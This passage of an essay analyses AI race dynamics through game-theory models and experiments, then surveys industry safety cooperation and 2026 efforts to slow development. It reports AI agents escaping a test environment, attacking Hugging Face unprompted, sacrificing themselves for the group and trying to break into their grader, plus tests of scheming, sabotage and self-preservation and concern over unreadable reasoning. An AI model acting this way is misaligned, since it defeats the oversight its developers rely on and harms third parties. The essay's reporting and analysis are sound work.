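In a stag hunt, the first factor can decide the outcome. The worse the disaster would be, the less a developer needs to trust its rival to be careful. If L is 35, a developer does best by being careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 80% likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 60% if L is 40 and to 11% if L is 60.

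Trust does not help in a prisoner's dilemma. If L is 20, a developer that is certain its rival will be careful gets 6.1 by rushing and 5 by being careful. Low exposure and shared downside don't solve the problem either, because they affect only what happens when the rival rushes. Solving it requires making joint care more rewarding or lone rushing less rewarding. In a footnote, Askell and colleagues make the general point that whatever solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the other way round.

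The obvious remedy is a fine for rushing. With L at 20, a fine of 1.2 units would reduce the lone rusher's result to 4.9 and turn the game into a stag hunt. Cooperation would still be fragile, because each developer would have to be 92% sure that the other would be careful. A fine of 2.4 units would make being careful the best choice whatever the rival did.

Sharing the prize also works. If the winner had to give the loser 3 of its 10 units, the thresholds would fall from 31 and 67 to 9.4 and 23.8. Developers who put L at 20 would then be in a stag hunt, even though AI would be just as dangerous. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions a related proposal, the Windfall Clause, under which companies would share extraordinary profits from AI with the wider world. Giving the money to the public would also make winning less attractive, but it would not compensate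 the loser.

Askell and colleagues assumed that being first brings an advantage, but acknowledged that companies entering a market later can learn from the pioneers and often do better. They also pointed out that AI may have no finish line, in which case companies would compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Falling behind would then be less disastrous, because a company could still catch up later.

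For simplicity, they often assumed that companies care only about profit, though they did not believe this and warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. They also thought that games played only once make cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against cheats.

### Races that last for many rounds

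Repeated interaction may do less to encourage cooperation on AI than on most other issues. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI arrives only once. A country that cheats and gets there first faces no later rounds in which others could punish it.

The threat of retaliation is weaker the sooner the players expect AGI. If the chance of its arrival in each round is 10%, they can expect nine more rounds before the race ends, and a cheat risks losing the rewards of cooperation in all of them. If the chance is 50%, they can expect only one. A pact that is easy to keep while AGI seems decades away could therefore collapse as AGI approaches, unless the players have become more afraid of disaster. Cooperation is also more likely to last if careful development is profitable before AGI arrives, as it might be if customers prefer reliable products.

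*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of working out their best move. Unsafe players move towards the prize s times as fast as safe players, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. A third type starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

In a race for a large, close prize, unsafe players finish s times as fast as safe ones, but each has probability p of losing its gains. Two players do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe whenever p is above 1 − 1/s. But for safe play to spread, it has to do better against a mixture of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe player gets all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. Averaged over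 the two kinds of rival, safe play does better only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

In Han and colleagues' model, if unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the outcome depends on the risk that unsafe play causes a disaster. Above 78%, players choose safety because they fear a disaster. Between 33% and 78%, all players would gain if everyone played safe, but unsafe play spreads anyway, so regulation is useful. Below 33%, players do better if everyone hurries, and Han and colleagues warn that safety rules would do harm.

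Leaving a 30% risk of disaster unregulated would be alarming. It looks acceptable in the model because players can lose no more than their winnings, and because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the players' average payoff. They found similar results in versions where a setback spreads to other players. But a disaster that kills people does much more harm than the loss of a prize, and most of the victims are not in the race, so the model is a better guide to failed products than to extinction.

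*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a summary of this group's later work, describes a way to avoid harmful regulation. Punishing every unsafe developer also holds back useful innovation in the low-risk zone. Punishing only those that had voluntarily promised to be safe reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle zone without holding back that innovation. Companies' own safety policies are promises of this kind, but a company that rewrites its policy seldom faces a penalty beyond bad publicity.

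### A selfish reason to pause

Other models are about governments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites several models of how uncertainty, information and rivalry between states can lead to risky deployment or too little spending on safety, including one by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether two purely selfish states could still want to pause.

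In the model, if a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes no risk but becomes less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from losing control, which can be far greater than 1. The outcome also depends on how far ahead one state is, how much better it is to win than to lose, and how uncertain the technology is.

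Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each will pause if the other does, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the state in front pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Their formulas show how bad a loss of control has to be to deter a race. If the states are level, the winner takes everything, and the technology is fairly predictable, both race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the world of Trust, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If the technology is twice as uncertain, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners brings a less reliable advantage.

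The results change again when one state has a clear lead. If it is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains in speed by racing, no value of C produces the world of Trust. Both states race if C is below about 1.4, and only the one behind races if C is between 1.4 and 3.6. Above 3.6 both pause, even at some levels of fear where equal states would have to trust each other to do so. At lower levels of fear, though, a leader that slows down may simply give its rival an opportunity.

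When both states "pause" in the model, one of them still goes on to win, safely. The model therefore describes a very careful race better than a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, so it is more relevant to Amodei's proposal than to the prohibition that campaigners want.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper and published by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, explains why superintelligence differs from most weapons. A missile harms the enemy and its owner worries only about retaliation, but an AI system that escapes control threatens the country that built it as much as any other. A country can therefore have a selfish reason for restraint. The essay says that the major powers still seem to expect more benefit than harm from racing, and it doesn't predict that states will pause.

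Roussel and colleagues think this may be changing because fear of AI is growing. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI summit in Britain and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and much of it concerns scientists and the public. The value of C that matters is the one decision-makers believe, and President Trump has dismissed the danger.

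### People who played the race

Fernández Domingos and Han studied how real people, rather than the rational players in models, behave in a race. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies, with 338 participants in the main analysis. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100.

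Unsafe choices carried a delayed risk. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafely. For a winner who had done so in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The two researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% acted no more safely than those facing 60%, and people who disliked risk in a separate test were no more careful than the rest. Going by the worked example, people should have responded more to the danger. Either people don't calculate in this way, or the two risks were too similar in their effect to show that they do.

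When Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the data afterwards, they found that the rival's behaviour mattered more. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to be less safe than those who were ahead. The paper's title presents this second pattern as causal, but the statistical support was borderline, and the authors warn against reading the results as causal.

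If the first pattern is real, it is moderately encouraging. People who copy unsafe behaviour may copy safe behaviour too, and participants in the experiment switched to safe play more often after a rival had been safe. But one early unsafe move could set off a chain of them. The experiment can't show whether competition itself makes people reckless, because every participant had a competitor. The game also posed no risk of harm to outsiders, and strangers playing online for small sums are not much like the boards of AI companies.

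Before that, the nearest thing to an experiment was *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI that dates from 2018. EA Crux Project's *Multipolar Trap*, a wiki page, cites 43 games between 2020 and 2024 as evidence that racing is the default outcome. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws its lessons from structured interviews with three senior facilitators of the game. The facilitators will have noticed things that equations leave out, but they relied on their own impressions and had no comparison group. One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its designers had a reason to make races easy to start. Games of this sort can show how a race might unfold, but they provide little evidence of how likely one is.

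AI systems are not a good substitute for human players. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race as the people in the experiment. The models had no strategy in common. Some could repeat the rules but lost track of the state of play, and doing the arithmetic for them could change their choices. Simulating OpenAI or Anthropic with chatbots is probably not yet a reliable way to predict how the companies will behave.

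### Whose losses count

All of these models require assumptions about the value of winning, the chance of disaster and the harm a disaster would do, and people who disagree about the race disagree about these assumptions. A model can show that someone who accepts certain numbers should expect a prisoner's dilemma, but not that the numbers are right. There are no past cases of superintelligence to estimate them from, and in surveys, experts' estimates of the chance of disaster range from almost nothing to near certainty.

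Even if people agreed on figures for the harm to the world, it would be unclear how much of that harm a developer takes into account. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the worst accidents. If an AI-assisted attack cost the world ten trillion dollars, the company responsible would go bankrupt but lose nothing beyond that. Its own L may then be below 31 even if the public's is far above 67. Extinction is an exception, because executives and shareholders would die with everyone else.

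Governments can therefore act without first settling how dangerous AI is. Liability, insurance and fines make a company bear more of the harm it might cause, which moves it from a prisoner's dilemma towards a stag hunt. They work best for accidents that a company would survive. For the largest disasters, they would have to apply to risky conduct before anything went wrong.

The models also leave out most of the motives and pressures of the people within each company or government. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government facing an election every four years may sacrifice its country's long-term interest to stay in power. A chief executive may likewise want to be first for fame, or be controlled by investors who want a quick return. Such leaders might race even if their company or country as a whole was in a stag hunt. Others might hold back in a prisoner's dilemma because they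 thought it wrong to endanger people. Askell and colleagues expect that many employees of AI companies would want to hold back for this reason.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticizes existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all arms races. Companies that share safety tests or look for faults in each other's systems are at least partly playing a different game. The argument that racing is unavoidable also depends largely on the assumption that the winner takes all. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, two equal states will be willing to pause together once C passes 0.8, about half the earlier threshold.

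Anyone who says that incentives force developers to race must believe that the prize for winning is large compared with the harm of a disaster, that rushing greatly improves the chance of winning, and that no fine or sharing of profits will change this. Sacks, who thinks the dangers are exaggerated, can consistently believe all three. That is harder for a chief executive who has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, unless he thinks a catastrophe would not be much worse than losing the race.

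## What AI companies have done together on safety

In July 2023, four months after the open letter that called for a pause, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association for work on AI safety and security. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Since then, AI companies have told one another about flaws in their models, tested each other's products and together kept quiet about a dangerous discovery, but none of this cooperation limited how fast any of them could develop AI.

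Some of these efforts required bigger sacrifices from the companies than others. Some staff time or a few hundred thousand dollars matters little to a company the size of Google. Admitting a fault in front of a competitor is harder, and falling behind a competitor is the hardest to accept.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum's research funding has cost its members relatively little. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations (*The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole, 2026). If the six members had split this equally over the Forum's three years, each would have paid about $600,000 a year.

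An agreement that all six signed in March 2025 asked more of them. It is voluntary and open only to members, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules;
- threats, such as hackers who try to break into a model or manipulate it;
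- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting without human control.

Companies can share information about flaws and threats fairly easily. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a company loses little by warning its rivals and may get a warning in return later. Information about dangerous capabilities is harder to share, because a company that warns its rivals about what its newest model can do also tells them how advanced the model is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, knowing how advanced rivals are can lead teams to cut their precautions.

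The agreement addresses this problem by restricting how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, says they may use it only to make AI safer and more secure, for example by improving their defences or testing their own models for the same danger. The brief concedes that sharing loses its value if companies fear it will put them at a competitive disadvantage. Restricting use can reduce that fear but not remove it, because a rival's engineers will still know what they have learned.

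Outsiders have little idea how much the members share. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* said it was unclear how the agreement was being used. Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers. It gave security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols as examples, but no numbers. It also mentioned no case of a company warning the others about a dangerous new capability. The public evidence is strongest for the information that was easiest to share, though warnings about new capabilities may well be too sensitive to mention.

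The Frontier Model Forum has also worked on common standards. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a scheme from March 2025 that sorts the results of biological safety tests into those companies should publish, share only with trusted experts or keep private. Two months later the Forum described an emerging consensus about the point at which a model's biological abilities may require further assessment or stronger safeguards, though reaching that point doesn't oblige a company to stop.

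The agreement's other limit is its membership. Neither Musk's SpaceXAI nor Hugging Face was among the six companies that Meserole listed in June 2026. The agreement therefore gave OpenAI and Hugging Face no channel for sharing information when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems the following month. The Forum had announced in February that it wanted to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May.

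### Keeping rivals from copying

Some of the Forum's work protects its members' business as well as the public. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but a competitor can also do it without permission by asking a model huge numbers of questions and collecting the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from February 2026, warned that a model copied this way may have the original's abilities without its safety measures. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying by Chinese competitors.

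The safety argument is reasonable. If somebody copies a model that is good at hacking and publishes the copy, criminals can use it without any safeguards. Meserole told Congress that efforts to protect American infrastructure would be ineffective unless the country also dealt with copying. But the companies would have wanted to stop copying even if every copy had been safe, because the copies compete with their products. Fudan University observed that an organization founded to advance safety research had become a channel for coordinating against distillation.

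This cooperation helps each of the participants stay ahead of Chinese companies, and they give up almost nothing for it. It doesn't slow the race, but it might make a slowdown easier later if Amodei is right that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over China. The companies would then have to use that lead to work on safety, which nothing in the arrangement requires.

### Testing each other's models

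In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results at the same time in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. All six models were already public, so neither company had to show the other anything it was still developing.

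OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's AI systems, using simulated situations to see whether a model would help with abuse, flatter users who had dangerous ideas, sabotage its task or try to preserve itself. OpenAI's tests of Claude also covered jailbreaks, scheming, made-up facts and whether Claude would follow a developer's rules over a user's conflicting request, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

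Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported clear concerns, although none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. The Claude models did well at following the right instructions and often declined to answer when they might have been wrong. Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own models.

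A company that wanted only good publicity would hardly have published that last finding, and OpenAI let a competitor tell the public that some of its models would help people make drugs. The exercise therefore caused both companies some embarrassment. It would have embarrassed them more if the models had been new, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

Anthropic was willing to let OpenAI look for faults in Claude, but not to let it use Claude to build competing models. Earlier in August, Engadget noted, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models.

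The exercise appears to have been a one-off. A more demanding version would let a rival test each model before release, when a bad result could delay the launch. The company would then risk its position in the race as well as its reputation, and the rival would have an incentive to find problems.

### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and people can read it for signs that a model is about to do something harmful. In July 2025 about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, universities and safety organizations published a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, with Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni as lead authors. The researchers described readable reasoning as a valuable opportunity that developers could easily lose. If developers train a model to produce reasoning that looks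 good, the text may stop reflecting how the model reaches its answers. Future models might also reason in long strings of numbers that nobody can read.

The researchers asked developers to measure how well people can monitor each model's reasoning, to publish the results, and to consider them when deciding how to train and release models. A company gave up very little by letting its staff sign, because the paper didn't bind any employer.

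However, if models that reason in numbers turned out to be far more capable, a company that followed this advice and insisted on readable words would fall behind one that didn't, and the two would be in a small version of the AI race. Researchers at rival companies recommended the same restraint before anyone had much to gain by abandoning it. That is probably the best time to agree, but it also means that their agreement has not been seriously tested.

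### A dangerous discovery

Issuing a public warning is one of the easiest things companies can do together. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies called for collective action, but much of the work they asked for would fall to hospitals, water companies and other possible victims.

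In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

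They had reported the weaknesses to the American government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Both planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

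Each company gave up much of the credit for a remarkable result by keeping the details secret. One company's silence would have achieved little if the other had published, so this is a small example of restraint that works only when both sides show it. The restraint was also unusually easy to maintain, because the government was closely involved and publishing a way to attack the internet's cryptography would have endangered each company's own customers.

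VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause their search for weaknesses and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. The joint statement announced no pause, and it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two of the companies had found such weaknesses independently, which gives that argument some support.

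VandeHei also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, sometimes slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He did not name the models or his sources. If he is right, a government has already held back frontier developers to some extent without a new law or treaty, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that the race is unavoidable.

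### Promises to the White House

Companies have also made joint promises to governments, and researchers can check whether they kept them. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, help people identify AI-generated content, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

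In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

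The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The Forum may have contributed to that gap, since it has published guidance partly meant to help companies keep their promises. But companies that already cared about safety were also more likely to join. Wang and colleagues also found that the first seven signatories did better than later ones, but this is nearly the same finding, because those seven were the Forum's six members plus Inflection, which scored 37%. Wealth alone can't explain the difference, since Apple and Nvidia are among the richest companies and scored 13% and 50%.

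The companies scored highest on identifying AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that did make them still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of these companies label content using a common industry standard that competitors developed together.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure can be right. There were three questions on this, so the other five companies could have scored at most two thirds each, which would make the average for all 16 no higher than 21%.

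A company could get a low score without having broken its promise. For most of the commitments, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. In other ways, the scoring was generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

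The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define exactly what counts as success and require companies to report what they did differently as a result.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made bolder promises. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, as well as companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep below that level.

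Most of the leading American signatories published a framework, though some other companies missed the deadline. The promise to publish is easy to check, but the promise to stop is much harder to check because each company sets its own threshold, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and can rewrite its framework, as OpenAI was doing in August 2026.

The Seoul promise made no exception for a company whose rivals kept developing their models. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause even if others did not, unless Anthropic sets its thresholds so high that it never expects to cross them without adequate safeguards. Keeping the Seoul promise could be far more demanding for companies than signing it was.

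### What companies share and what they keep

The table grades the main examples. "Low" means mostly staff time and small amounts of money, "moderate" means a loss of reputation, credit or useful secrets, and "high" means a risk of falling behind a rival.

| What companies did | Cost | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for research and signed public warnings | Low | Better defences and a good reputation |
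| Told one another about jailbreaks and other flaws | Low | Protection against the same attacks |
| Shared information about copying | Low | Protection for their products and their lead |
| Tested each other's public models | Moderate | A fresh look at their faults |
| Let staff recommend readable reasoning | Low, but possibly high to follow | A way to monitor models |
| Kept findings about cryptography secret | Moderate | Time for defenders to prepare |
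| Made promises to the White House | Low to moderate | Goodwill from the government |
| Promised in Seoul to stop at a threshold | Low to sign, high to keep | Goodwill from several governments |

Companies have cooperated most where doing so required little of them or protected them all. None of the examples clearly shows a company accepting a disadvantage against a rival for the sake of safety. The closest is the pause in cryptography research that the administration asked for, but nobody outside the companies and the government seems to know who agreed to it.

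Cost does not explain everything, however. Companies averaged only 34% on the White House commitment to pay outsiders to report flaws, and eight scored zero, even though such payments are cheap for a large company and make its own products safer. Secrecy is unlikely to explain the low scores, because a company that offers rewards wants people to know about them.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that AI companies' policies discourage outside researchers, who may fear legal action if they probe a model for faults. This suggests that companies care about control as well as cost. When OpenAI tested Claude, Anthropic knew who the testers were and could publish its own findings about OpenAI. Members of the Forum exchange information in confidence and under rules about its use. By contrast, a programme that rewards people for finding faults invites strangers to look for embarrassing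 ones whenever they choose. The results on information sharing also fit this explanation. All 16 companies belonged to some forum for exchanging information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

The record is much less informative about agreements on the speed of development. A company that warns its rivals about a jailbreak loses very little even if they never warn it in return, so companies could share information successfully for years whether their choices about speed form a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

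These years also do not show that companies would refuse to slow down together, because the Forum's members had not tried to. Their task was to exchange information and develop good practices. Their cooperation may have made a later agreement easier, since their safety staff now know one another and have a confidential way to talk. That familiarity could matter a great deal in a stag hunt. Members may also know more than the public does about which of their rivals keep their promises.

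AI companies' joint safety efforts have mostly lacked enforcement. The Forum's agreement is voluntary, and the White House attached no penalties to its commitments. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the three companies hoped to launch their own standards body by early 2027 but had not specified its enforcement powers. Agreements can work without penalties when companies would gain little by cheating, but an agreement on the speed of AI development might need them.

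The Forum's members spent about a year working out with lawyers and technical experts what they could safely tell one another before signing their agreement in March 2025. It took that long even though most of the information concerned attacks that all of them wanted to stop.

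## The attempt to agree on a slower pace in 2026

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several frontier developers said publicly that AI progress should slow down, and their companies began discussing how to slow it together. Their earlier joint work had not limited how fast any of them developed AI, so these months provide the clearest evidence so far of whether they can agree on such a limit.

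### The July statement

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government for tools rather than a slowdown. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time".

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement on the day it appeared. The signatories, who later numbered 1,171, included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. People in such posts help decide what their companies train and when, so some of the pressure they complained about comes from one another.

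Schulman said he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need a way to coordinate. An opinion is common knowledge when everyone holds it and knows that the others hold it too. This can decide the outcome of a stag hunt. After July, senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could no longer easily say that their counterparts had no interest in slowing down. But signing required little of them, and they had asked a government to act, so they still didn't know what any of the others would give up.

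### An incident and a resignation

The same month, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Amodei later described them as a "fanatically devoted collective". Without being asked, they attacked targets unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the agents tried to break into the system grading them.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with the same motives and greater abilities might be able to take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar, less serious incidents, and he wanted every frontier developer to behave as if the attack had been its own fault.

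An incident like this can change developers' incentives as well as their mood. In the worked example of two developers, a few percentage points of extra risk made rushing the worse choice. A public accident may raise every developer's estimate of the risk at once, and each can see that its rivals are alarmed too.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build models that can improve themselves, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. One resignation is little evidence of what companies will do, but Coxon had worked inside both, including Anthropic, the more cautious of the two.

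### Amodei's three steps

A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 to study how to control AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could study these behaviors.

That explains why extra time had become useful. Two other developments convinced him that it had become necessary. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

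1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits them. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

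Amodei said that the steps need not come in strict order and that some might be much harder than others. Companies would slow down at the second step, when their rivals would too, and he wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was not asking companies to act against their own interests, so his plan suits companies in a stag hunt better than companies in a prisoner's dilemma.

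### The rivals' answer

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed Amodei the same day. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) covered Altman's and Musk's endorsements within hours. Altman's reply was the most specific. The blogger Manton Reece quoted him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and saying that the subject had dominated recent discussions at OpenAI. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators. Reece, who prefers OpenAI's products, noted that Altman and Amodei don't agree on very much.

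OpenAI disclosed that it had been talking to Anthropic and Google for weeks before the endorsements. Those talks later became part of the argument over whether the companies had broken competition law.

Within three days, Altman went further and wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress to act, though he stressed that pacing does not mean stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*, 2026). He also acknowledged that the new emphasis on safety would have downsides, but thought they were worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026).

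On 12 September, Altman matched the easy part of the plan. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) led with his promise about evaluators, which he could make without knowing what any limit on speed would be. In October, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to pace the technology at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how to do it.

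The newsletter's subtitle, "How Smart Is Too Smart?", points to one reason. A limit on the pace of development needs something to measure, and each obvious candidate has a flaw. If companies limited the computing power they use for training, they could still progress quickly by finding better algorithms. If they limited test scores, a company could train its model to score lower. A minimum interval between models would encourage companies to make each new model a bigger advance. The companies would also start from different positions, so any single rule would hurt some more than others. These problems don't make agreement impossible, but they mean that three executives can sincerely support "pacing" while each has a different limit in mind.

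### The White House Accord

The American government declined to help. Trump dismissed the dangers the next day, and Sacks dared the companies to slow down on their own. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called the developers' agreement a rare moment but noted that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

The government's alternative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, came on 29 September. Amodei signed it alongside Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories differed from the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them, while Musk, whose company was not a Forum member in June, had now signed a safety text with his main competitors.

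Mascellino set out the Accord's four layers of control. First, a company's own controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team checks that those controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

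Banks and other large companies have long organized their controls in much this way, and it is a sensible way to catch negligence. The layers would also help to enforce a limit on the pace of development, because the same auditor could check whether a company was keeping to it. But the Accord contains no such limit, so a company could pass every check while developing AI as fast as it could.

The Accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although the text says its measures might one day become law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the same occasion the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

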